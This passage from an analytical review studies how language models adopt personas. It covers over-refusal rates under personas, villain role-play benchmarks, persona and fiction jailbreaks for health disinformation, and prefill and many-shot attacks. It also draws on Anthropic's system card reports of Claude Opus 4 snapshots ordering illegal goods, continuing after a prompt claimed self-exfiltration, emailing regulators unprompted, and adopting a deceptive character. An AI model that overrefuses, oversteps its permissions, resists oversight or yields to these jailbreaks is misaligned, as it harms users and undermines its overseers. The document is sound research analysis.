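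Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as affected if it significantly lowered accuracy on at least one of the 24 datasets. By that standard, GPT-4-Turbo was the least susceptible, with 42% of personas affected, compared with 80% for both Llama-2-70b-chat and the June version of ChatGPT-3.5. With 24 comparisons per persona, however, a significant drop on one dataset could easily occur by chance. Five months later, a new version of ChatGPT-3.5 was affected by every persona, so even a reliable ranking would apply only to particular versions. Gupta and colleagues could not say whether the abstentions came from pretraining, training on human feedback or fixed rules applied to the output.

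Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, followed this up with 16 open models and 15 similar personas. They measured over-refusal, which they call false refusal, and found the most when they asked models to rate how offensive a text was. Newer models did not always do better:

| Family | Older model | False refusals | Newer model | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
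| Llama | Llama2-13B | 87% | Llama3.2-3B | 0.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5-32B | 17% | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% |
| Gemma | Gemma-7B | 0.2% | Gemma2-9B | 13% |

Llama2-13B refused the most requests, but it was not the model most affected by personas. It already refused about 75% of these requests with no persona, and personas added only 12 percentage points. Gemma2-9B almost never refused without a persona, so personas accounted for nearly all of its 13% refusal rate. Testing only with personas would have made Llama2-13B's general tendency to refuse look like a persona effect. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that earlier work overestimated persona effects in this way, because the choice of model and task mattered more.

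Their method searched for openings such as "I cannot" or "as an AI", so it counted refusals to adopt the persona together with refusals to do the task.

### Details that should make no difference

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave models personas that should have had no effect, such as prompts that told the model only its name or only its favourite colour. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Accuracy changed significantly on between 14% and 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and some drops were close to 30 percentage points.

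Those percentages overstate how often a randomly chosen name would matter. For each task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the score without a persona with the worst score among twelve names or six colours. The worst of twelve scores will usually be below average even when names make no difference. If random variation alone moved each score by about one point, the worst of twelve would typically be about 1.6 points below average. However, in a regression that used all the names and colours, the researchers still found that these details lowered accuracy on average, so picking the worst case doesn't fully explain the effect.

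Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. Adding a sentence saying that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect the quality of the answer helped only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues call the absence of such effects "robustness", a much narrower meaning than good conduct under pressure. Their result complicates any comparison between a persona and an empty prompt. The name Gustavo has no bearing on skill at algebra, so a drop in accuracy under that name is not persona uptake. It probably reflects the disturbance any extra text can cause. A fair test of the librarian persona would therefore compare it with an equally detailed persona whose job is irrelevant to the task.

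### Steadiness and susceptibility

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model takes on a character's opinions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tests for this with a method from an earlier benchmark of 15 models. The model receives one of 100 short personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answers 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. It answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that allows very little randomness in the choice of each token.

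Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average answer of persona $p$ to question $q$, and let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of the repeated answers. With $|P|$ personas and $|Q|$ questions, the two measures are

$$R=\left(\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right)^{-1},\qquad S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

where $\bar\mu_q$ is the average answer to question $q$ across all personas. $R$ stands for robustness, and it is high when the model gives the same answer each time the same persona faces the same question. $S$ stands for susceptibility, and it is high when different personas give different answers.

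These names can be misleading. Suppose, for example, three models each answer one question four times as a traditionalist and four times as a rebel.

| Model | As the traditionalist | As the rebel | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows personas steadily | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Unlimited | 1.5 |
| Ignores personas | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Follows personas erratically | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

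The first two models are equally "robust", although one adopts every persona and the other adopts none. We therefore can't use $R$ to identify a model that is immune to personas. $S$ is better for this, but it doesn't measure whether the answers suit the character. If the first model swapped its answers, so that the rebel deferred to authority and the traditionalist didn't, $S$ would still be 1.5.

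The 15-model benchmark found enormous differences in $R$ and modest ones in $S$. These nine models cover the range:

| Model | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
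| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's $R$ of 107.7 means an average standard deviation of about 0.009 points. If one answer in ten differs from the others by a single point, the standard deviation is about 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore get its score if about 3% of the combinations of persona and question had one such answer and the rest had ten identical answers. For Grok 4 to get its score, nearly every combination would need to have one.

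The two Claude models still changed their answers from one persona to the next about as much as a typical model, with a susceptibility ($S$) of 0.75, near the middle of the 15 models. They play personas very consistently, but their $R$ alone could be misread as resistance to personas. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest susceptibility, at 0.663 and 0.667, and the margins of error are too wide to say which is lower.

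The personas clearly changed the models' answers. On questions about respect for authority, the models averaged 4.6 when playing a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December, 1.6 when playing a sceptical statistician, and about 2.6 without a persona.

The benchmark may miss some cases in which a model adopted its persona, because it required every answer to start with a number. Some models persistently opened with phrases like "As a …" instead. The benchmark counted these replies as failures and tried again. If a model never gave a valid rating for some question under a persona, the benchmark dropped that persona for that model. These rules discard some of the clearest signs that a model had taken on a character's voice.

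### Which stage of training matters

The benchmark's researchers propose that $R$ is mainly determined by post-training (all training after the initial text prediction) and $S$ by pretraining. Their evidence is that the developer accounts for about 96% of the variance in $R$, while model size makes no systematic difference. $S$ does not cluster by developer, and its highest value is only 1.6 times its lowest, as one might expect if companies pretrain on similar text.

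Clustering by developer doesn't show that post-training causes the differences, though, because models from one company may also share pretraining data, architecture and much else. The pattern also depends heavily on one company, since the two Claude models account for more than four fifths of the total squared variation in $R$. The two Gemini models differ almost threefold in $R$.

Costa and Vicente tested this more directly by comparing copies of the same models. They trained one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on code with security flaws, and another copy of each on secure code. The insecure code raised $S$ by 70% on average, with increases from 37% to 112%. The gap between the lowest and highest of the 15 models is only 57%. If a short course of further training can change $S$ that much, pretraining can't fix it permanently.

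However, the higher $S$ came from more extreme answers, not richer portrayals of the personas. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave an answer of 0 or 5 in 73% of cases, up from 19%, and such answers push the personas' averages further apart. In a repeat of the GPT-4o test with a personality questionnaire, training on secure code left $S$ almost unchanged. It may therefore still be true that pretraining sets $S$ and that ordinary further training mostly doesn't change it, which is a weaker version of the claim about pretraining.

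The same experiment supports the claim that post-training affects $R$, which fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. But $R$ also fell by 60% after training on secure code, which was supposed to be harmless. It is hard to regard $R$ as a measure of moral firmness if ordinary programming examples can reduce it that much.

A simpler possibility is that some models just answer everything less variably. Low temperature magnifies this difference. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.1, that means the tenth power. Suppose a model is choosing between ratings of 3 and 4 and prefers 4:

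| Probability of answering 4 at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.1 | R |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 98.3% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 99.98% | 69 |

An increase from 60% to 70% multiplies $R$ by nine. The thirtyfold gap between Claude and Grok could therefore come from a fairly small difference in how decisive the models are, even if they represent a character equally well.

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, even when no persona or moral question is involved. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities that open models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison, the instruction-tuned version spread its probability less evenly than the untuned version. In one format, a tuned Gemma model choosing a number from 1 to 30 gave practically all its probability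 to 17.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning steadily concentrates the probabilities for the first token of a reply, which in the morality test is normally the rating itself. The effect may also depend on the details of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced two lines of models through the same three stages of post-training and found that they lost output diversity at different stages. Together, these findings suggest that the benchmark's link between $R$ and post-training is correct, but that $R$ may have little to do with personas or morals.

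Repeating the questionnaire without a persona would help to settle this. If Claude's answers are just as steady without one, its high $R$ reflects a general habit. In a related check, Costa and Vicente asked multiple-choice knowledge questions with no persona. In GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, repeated answers agreed less often after both kinds of training, so at least some of the loss of steadiness was not specific to personas.

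The benchmark's researchers explain Claude's steadiness more favourably. Anthropic has trained models to criticise their own answers against written principles, and the researchers conjecture that this gives Claude a clearer idea of how people with different values would judge a situation. That could also be true, but both explanations predict a high $R$.

### From differences to causes

Comparisons like these can show that models differ if each test includes a no-persona baseline and enough repeats, but they are much less useful for finding out why. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from companies that make separate choices about pretraining text, instruction tuning, safety training and default settings, and any of these could explain why only one model played the librarian. Even Ansari's pairs, which hold pretraining constant, change everything in instruction tuning at once.

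Salomon and colleagues propose a follow-up with several characters who are not programmers, several models from each company, and biographies with and without explicit statements about behaviour. That would show whether the librarian result is typical of each company's models, and whether GPT-5.5 responds to anything in a persona besides such statements. To find the cause, a researcher would have to train copies of one model that differ in only one respect, such as the amount of role-play in their training.

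Most of the tests also give the model only one request, so they don't cover longer conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona drifted back towards their usual rate of refusing unsafe requests as conversations went on.

Opus 4.8 turns down programming work when told it is a librarian named Linnea, so it can clearly take on a character. If it stays civil when told to play a villain, the reason must be something other than an inability to adopt a persona.

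## Comparing models on villains and harmful personas

Researchers test villain personas in two main ways. Some ask a model to play a villain in a story and score how faithfully it portrays the character. Others give the model a harmful role and count how often it gives harmful help. The evidence so far gives little support for using the first result to predict the second, even though a model that plays a swindler badly may seem unlikely to help one.

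### Acting a villain

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Moral RolePlay, a benchmark built from scenes in novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into paragons (such as Jean Valjean), flawed but good people, egoists and villains (such as Joffrey Baratheon), and labelled each character with traits such as "loyal" or "deceitful". The test uses 200 characters from each of these four moral levels. Each of 18 leading models from 2025 received a prompt that described the model as an expert actor and supplied a character's profile and a scene to play.

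Language models did the scoring. They listed every way in which the performance didn't fit the character, gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5, and computed

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total severity, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst inconsistency, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates longer parts for having more chances to go wrong. Suppose a character speaks six times and has two inconsistencies, of severity 3 and 2. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.1. One more inconsistency of severity 1 would lower it to 2.6.

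| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Grok 4 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
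| Qwen3 Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 |

All 18 models scored lower on villains than on paragons. The average drop of 0.59 is modest, equal to a little more than one extra minor inconsistency per character. It persisted when the prompt was changed from "you are playing" the character to "you are" the character, and letting models reason before they answered made hardly any difference.

General skill as a chatbot was a poor predictor of villain scores. GLM-4.6 played villains best but ranked only tenth on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Across the 18 models, the correlation between Arena scores and villain scores was about 0.04. However, the researchers chose models from near the top of Arena, and a narrow range usually weakens a correlation, so chatbots with much lower Arena scores might well play villains worse.

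Yi and colleagues also argue that villains are disproportionately hard for models with strong safety training, and they point to Claude. Their figures support this only weakly. The average score dropped by 0.72 from paragons to villains for the four Claude entries (two models, each with and without extended reasoning), and by 0.56 for the other 14. But DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop, 0.85, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the third-best score for egoists. Qwen3 Max came last on villains, but it also came last on paragons, so it seems to be weak at role-play in general.

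The longer version of the paper, which Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) released first, reports which traits lost the most points. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.55 for hypocritical characters, 3.54 for deceitful ones and 3.39 for manipulative ones. Across all four levels, negative traits averaged 3.41 and positive traits 3.16. The researchers conclude that models do worst on traits that safety training discourages. However, loyal characters had a higher penalty than manipulative ones at every level that had both, and safety training seems unlikely to discourage loyalty.

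The trait labels also leave much of the variation in penalties unexplained. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both labelled malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 played both sides of a confrontation between Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, and Erawan, a paranoid king. In its version, Maeve gave away the location of a valuable key and started snarling, and Erawan threatened to send her home in pieces. GLM-4.6 wrote the scene as a wary battle of wits and lost half as many points. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression. Another possibility is that scheming is harder to write than a shouting match, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and what each wants the other to believe.

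### Safety training, skill or the judge

Moral RolePlay can't separate these explanations because it compares finished models, which differ in much more than safety training. Its scores do offer some evidence that the cause is a general habit of being considerate rather than training against helping people do harm. Nearly three quarters of the average drop in scores comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, and very little comes between egoists and villains. Training against helping people do harm would probably cause most of the drop to come at villains, since a selfish merchant does nothing that a safety policy forbids.

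Rarity doesn't explain why scores drop for egoists either. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset, so models may have seen few examples of them in training. But egoists are more common than paragons (27.5% versus 23.6%) and still score half a point lower.

The language model used as a judge may also apply a rigid standard of how a manipulative person behaves, deducting points whenever such a character loses her temper, even though villains in novels do so fairly often. Having the same judge score the novelists' own dialogue would help test for this. If the novelists' villains also scored lower than their paragons, part of the drop in scores would not be due to how models play villains.

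In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the cause. They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open models act them out in scenes with three characters. GPT-4o judged the results. Scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower, depending on the model. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters.

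They then rewrote the profiles to reverse each character's morals. Making good characters bad lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, while making bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. This difference suggests that rewriting itself lowers the score, perhaps by making the profile less coherent. If that effect is the same in both directions, the change of morals shifts the score by about 13 points and the rewriting lowers it by about 9.

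Their most useful experiment compared two stages of OLMo-3.1-32B, one after instruction tuning and one after the model had also been through preference training. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

| Score | Moral, before | Moral, after | Immoral, before | Immoral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
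| Human-likeness | 10.8 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Quality of the story | 32.5 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

Preference training made the stories much better, including those about immoral characters, but it nearly halved the fidelity of the immoral characters. A general loss of skill would not explain both results. A preference for nice characters in the judge is also an unlikely explanation, because such a judge should have given higher marks to villains that had become nicer.

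Jun and colleagues also found a way to give the immoral parts of a profile extra weight during text generation, without retraining the model. It raised the fidelity of Qwen3-8B's immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 and of Mistral-Small's from 15.8 to 24.4, so these models could evidently play villains more faithfully than they normally did.

This is good evidence that training can suppress villain role-play, but it comes from one model family, and preference training covers much more than safety. It rewards whatever answers people or other models preferred, which are probably mostly polite and helpful. Some of the gap also existed before preference training, and Jun and colleagues suggest that scenes of conflict and manipulation may be harder to write.

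*RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas for role-playing models, provides similar evidence. It reports that when a character's values conflict with conventional morality, models tend to choose the conventional option even though the prompt states the role explicitly. The difficulty of the dilemma made little difference, which is some evidence against lack of skill as the explanation. A model that plays the role but keeps the default assistant's values would behave roughly this way.

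### Giving harmful help in a role

A model that keeps its values when it plays a villain should also keep them when a harmful role involves a real user. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave five models a system prompt telling them to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They then asked ten questions, such as whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, twice each.

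| Model | False answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 of 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 20 |

The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. The prompt also included an instruction to invent references to leading journals, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

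Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to give false information in more than half of its 20 answers and complied in the rest. With so small a sample, its true rate of false answers could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Natansh Modi said that partial resistance proves effective safeguards are technically achievable. That seems right, but a partial refusal doesn't show what kind of safeguard caused it. Cyprus Mail paraphrased an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude is trained to be cautious about medical claims and to decline requests for misinformation. Claude may therefore have refused because the requests resembled ones in its training, and it might have done worse on a subject its training covered less, such as false advice about pensions.

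The system prompt gave the models a task and a tone but hardly any character, so these results are better evidence of how readily models comply with harmful requests than of how well they adopt personas. One of the study's senior researchers also stressed that the results don't reflect the models' normal behaviour.

A follow-up study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026), tested whether using a character affects how chatbots respond to requests for health disinformation. The test used 90 such requests, typed into six public chatbots in November 2025. Thirty were direct, 30 were framed through a character, and 30 were framed as fiction. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented a false health claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

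| Chatbot | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Gemini refused every direct request for disinformation, as Claude and ChatGPT did, but nearly always complied when the request included a character or a story. Its refusals seem to have depended on how the request was worded, which a test using only direct requests would have missed. Grok gave about half as much disinformation when the request included a character as when asked directly, so a character can evidently reduce harmful compliance as well as increase it.

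Claude and ChatGPT in effect passed a rewording test, but it was an easy one because the prompts came from a 2023 study and developers have had time to train against them or similar ones. The results also cover each company's whole product, which may include filters outside the model. That might be why Copilot did so much worse with GPT-5 than ChatGPT did with GPT-5.1.

The fiction column may overstate the harm. For example, a chatbot might write a story in which a quack tells a patient that sunscreen causes cancer and nobody corrects him. The reviewers could count that as disinformation under their rule, but it would probably score well on Moral RolePlay.

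Benign roles can make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a method based on roles such as mother and judge cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs on one benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also uses critics in similar roles to review and refine the answers, so the persona alone may account for only part of the reduction.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* that automatically written personas cut GPT-4o's refusals on one benchmark from about 99% to 1%, but the share of answers judged harmful rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%.

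### Bad acting and harmful help in the same models

A few models appear in both kinds of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had almost the same villain score on Moral RolePlay (2.56 and 2.54), but Claude gave no disinformation in Modi's 90 attempts, while Grok gave it in 54. DeepSeek V3 had the second-lowest villain score of the 18 models, and a model of that name had the 81.4% rate of unsafe outputs. Treating poor villain acting as a sign of safety would have placed DeepSeek V3 among the safest models.

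These comparisons are rough, since they combine different tests and possibly different versions of a model. But the results make sense if playing a deceiver and deceiving a user are different tasks. The false health answers needed a confident tone and some made-up references. Playing Maeve requires developing a deception over several turns that another character might believe. GPT-4o gave false answers all 20 times, so unwillingness to write deceptive text can't be the main reason a closely related model, ChatGPT-4o, scored lower on villains than on heroes.

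Two studies measured villain acting and safety in the same models. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) trained copies of LLaMA-3-8B on role-play dialogue with different proportions of villains, from none to half. As the proportion rose, the models played roles better and scored worse on safety. Jun and colleagues ran a safety classifier on their models' dialogue before and after strengthening the immoral parts of the character profiles. For immoral characters, the share of lines flagged as unsafe rose from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen3-8B and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral-Small.

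Both studies found that making a given model a better villain also made it somewhat less safe. This doesn't conflict with the comparison of Claude and Grok, because models from different companies differ in many other ways that affect safety. Neither study tested whether a model that plays villains badly would still give a user harmful help in some other role. A researcher could test this directly by giving each model the same malicious profiles twice, once with a scene to play and once with a user who wants help, and scoring both.

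### What better villains would cost

Models that play villains poorly are less useful for fiction, which needs convincing antagonists. A crime writer has little use for a con artist who confesses too early. The problem extends well beyond villains, because the largest drop in scores comes with egoists, who are about ten times as common as villains in the Moral RolePlay dataset. Yi and colleagues add that a model unable to portray the full range of human behaviour is less useful in social science. For example, a simulated housing market would be misleading if every landlord kept the rent down out of consideration for tenants.

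Most of the missing content also seems fairly harmless. Even after Jun and colleagues strengthened their villains, the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of lines. They conclude that ordinary generation suppresses content that isn't unsafe.

However, a model that can sustain a manipulative character throughout a conversation could manipulate the person it is talking to. A classifier that checks one line at a time would probably miss this, because each line of skillful manipulation can look innocent. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure persuasion that builds over a long conversation, and that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain. One extra minor inconsistency per character is a small problem by comparison, and a novelist can fix it by rewriting the scene.

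That argument is sound only if poor acting makes a model safer, and the results for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 suggest that developers can't count on that. A model can play villains badly and still tell people that sunscreen causes cancer. Safety and good acting may also conflict less than the argument assumes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused or corrected every request for health disinformation, and it was also one of the best models at playing selfish people.

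## Developers' audits and the dataset left out of Claude Opus 4's training

Most of the comparisons so far tested finished models, so the researchers could only guess which part of the training mattered. A developer can test a model repeatedly during training. In 2025, Anthropic found through such tests that it had accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training. Versions of the model trained without that dataset would take on criminal roles that the finished model almost always declines.

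### Harmful roles in the system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how a dataset was left out of Opus 4's training. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4, copies saved at different points in training.

The snapshots often complied when a system prompt asked for harmful behaviour, even in extreme cases. In one simulated scenario, the system prompt made the model a shopping assistant for criminal markets and gave it tools for searching and ordering. Early snapshots ordered illegal drugs and stolen identity data, and tried extensively to find material for a nuclear weapon. In other scenarios they gave detailed advice on making drugs and explosives. The shopping role included little personality, only a name, some areas of expertise and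 a few instructions about manner, so the scenario tests obedience more than acting, as with the false health answers that Modi and colleagues collected.

These failures consistently required a custom system prompt. Without one, the model had what Anthropic calls a strong aversion to harmful uses, so testing with harmful questions alone would probably have missed the problem.

Anthropic also tested system prompts for applications that would deceive their users, such as a medical advice service that exists to sell sham products. Early snapshots went along with these prompts in almost every case. The final model went along with them much less often, at about the same rate as earlier Claude models.

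While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had left out the only dataset with harmful system prompts when it fine-tuned Claude Opus 4 (trained it further on chosen examples). Apparently, the model had learned to refuse harmful requests from users without being shown during fine-tuning how to respond to harmful instructions in the system prompt.

The final model very rarely fails in this way. When it does, it has usually been given both a harmful system prompt and an extensive prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply for it to continue. The prefill usually has to be repeated on every turn and often requires detailed knowledge that typical users lack. Users of the Claude app can't prefill replies, but developers with direct access to the model could.

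A prefill can plausibly succeed where a role description fails because it shows the character already giving harmful help, rather than just stating what the character is like. In the mixture account, a sentence of such help favours the villain much more strongly than a sentence of biography. Anthropic found that an early snapshot was seriously vulnerable to prefills alone, and that targeted changes reduced this vulnerability but left the final model slightly worse than its predecessors.

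Another technique gives the model a long invented history in which the assistant has already behaved badly many times. On one test of this kind, the final Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice, almost the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. On a test of single, plainly harmful requests, it gave harmless answers 98.4% of the time. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many examples of bad conduct could still change the model's character after descriptions of a bad character had mostly stopped working.

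### What the omission explains

It is tempting to treat this as an experiment in which Anthropic removed a dataset, resistance disappeared, and then Anthropic put the dataset back and resistance returned. Fortune (2025) told it roughly this way, reporting that the company had largely fixed the problem by restoring the dataset. But Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several different types of intervention to solve the problem. For the applications that deceive their users, the published evidence fills only two of the four cells that a proper experiment would need:

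| | Dataset missing | Dataset restored |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other changes | Complied in almost every case | Not reported |
| With the other changes | Not reported | Complied much less, like earlier Claude models |

The table doesn't show how much of the drop in compliance came from restoring the dataset. If compliance fell from 95% to 5%, for example, restoring the dataset alone might have reduced it to 10%, in which case it caused most of the drop, or only to 80%, in which case the other changes did.

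The snapshots also differed in how much training they had received. The earliest were often incoherent and would role-play personas with various goals, many undesirable. The final model does this only when prompted to fairly directly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better-established default character, which many kinds of further training might have produced. In later training, Anthropic also used a few prompts derived from its own tests, though it doubts that this affected the final results much.

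The early snapshots offer a cleaner comparison, because the same model, with the same training, resisted harmful requests as the default assistant and complied with them in an assigned role. Differences in training can't explain that, so whatever taught the model to refuse when acting as the assistant did not carry over to the roles. This is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by mismatched generalisation, and the conclusion holds whether or not the missing dataset was the main cause.

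The final model offers some evidence that the repair was also fairly narrow. In one set of scenarios, the system prompt told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's computers without permission and should continue operating independently, and the final model generally did. Anthropic regards this as part of the same broader problem of excessive deference. Ordinary training had done little to discourage the behaviour, and Anthropic added targeted training only very late. By contrast, Opus 4 had mostly stopped selling sham medicine when instructed to. If it had learned a general rule about keeping its values in any role, both behaviours would probably have improved together.

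The final model still responded to system prompts. In another simulation, the system prompt told it to act boldly in line with its values, and it emailed regulators and a news outlet about fraud at a fictional drug company. Opus 4's resistance to harmful roles was therefore selective, which rules out one explanation for apparent immunity, that the model responds weakly to all instructions.

Anthropic had a second accident with the same model, this time because of data it had included. In an earlier study, its researchers had placed Claude in a fictional setting and recorded it behaving deceptively. About 150,000 of the published transcripts ended up in Opus 4's pretraining text, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the deceptive character, mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive formatting or asked similar questions.

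To fix this, Anthropic gave the model prompts from the study and trained it to answer as Claude Sonnet 3.7 would, since that model had not been trained on the transcripts. The character largely disappeared. Although this wasn't a controlled experiment, it is somewhat easier to interpret than the case of the missing dataset, because the unwanted character had recognisable details, such as mentions of a fictional chicken company, and Anthropic's fix targeted only that character.

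### What developers want a model to do with a persona

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both allow a model to take on a role. Anthropic aims much of its later training at making Claude fit a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 lets a business give Claude another name and personality, but not use a persona to remove Claude's principles. It compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from one part to the next. Claude also shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A model that follows this rule might sometimes miss the top grade in Lu and colleagues' grading scheme, because that grade required a model never to mention being an AI.

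OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar position by ranking instructions, so an assigned character can override a default about manners but not a hard safety rule. Under both policies, a model behaves correctly when it plays a pirate and when it declines to play a swindler. A developer therefore wants a model to adopt harmless personas reliably and to rarely comply with harmful requests under the others. An average across both kinds of persona would not show whether a model meets both goals, because a model that follows every persona could get the same score as one that follows none.

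The early Opus 4 snapshots readily followed system prompts, even those with instructions that the policies say no developer may give. Training may need to include examples of harmful system prompts because the rest of it rewards obedience to system prompts.

Some personas fall between the harmless pirate and the dishonest swindler. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with system prompts asking it to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic counts this as a loss of honesty under pressure. But a toy shop might tell its chatbot to say that elves made the trains. A parent who asks where the trains come from would probably be happy with that answer, unless they were asking because of a safety recall. Whether the answer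 is good role-play or a lie depends on why the customer is asking, which the chatbot can't learn from the system prompt alone.

### How an automated behavioural audit works

Anthropic got much of its evidence about Opus 4 from automated behavioural audits. In these audits, a person writes a short instruction describing a behaviour to look for. An auditor model then designs a situation and tries to bring out the behaviour in a conversation with the model under test (the target). A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it.

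For example, the auditor might be told to find out whether the target will help a landlord cheat tenants. It could write a system prompt making the target a letting agent's assistant, play the landlord, and invent the contents of a tenancy database whenever the target looks something up. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. It can also prefill the target's replies. Anthropic mostly used an auditor without the usual safety training, because other models would not readily write the harmful material that some of the tests require.

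For Opus 4, people wrote 207 instructions, and Anthropic reported scores from 414 conversations with the final model, two per instruction. The conversations generally ran to 32 turns. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored each one from 1 to 10 on ten qualities, such as how dangerously Opus 4 behaved and how far it departed from the persona of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic now runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scores roughly 30 qualities.

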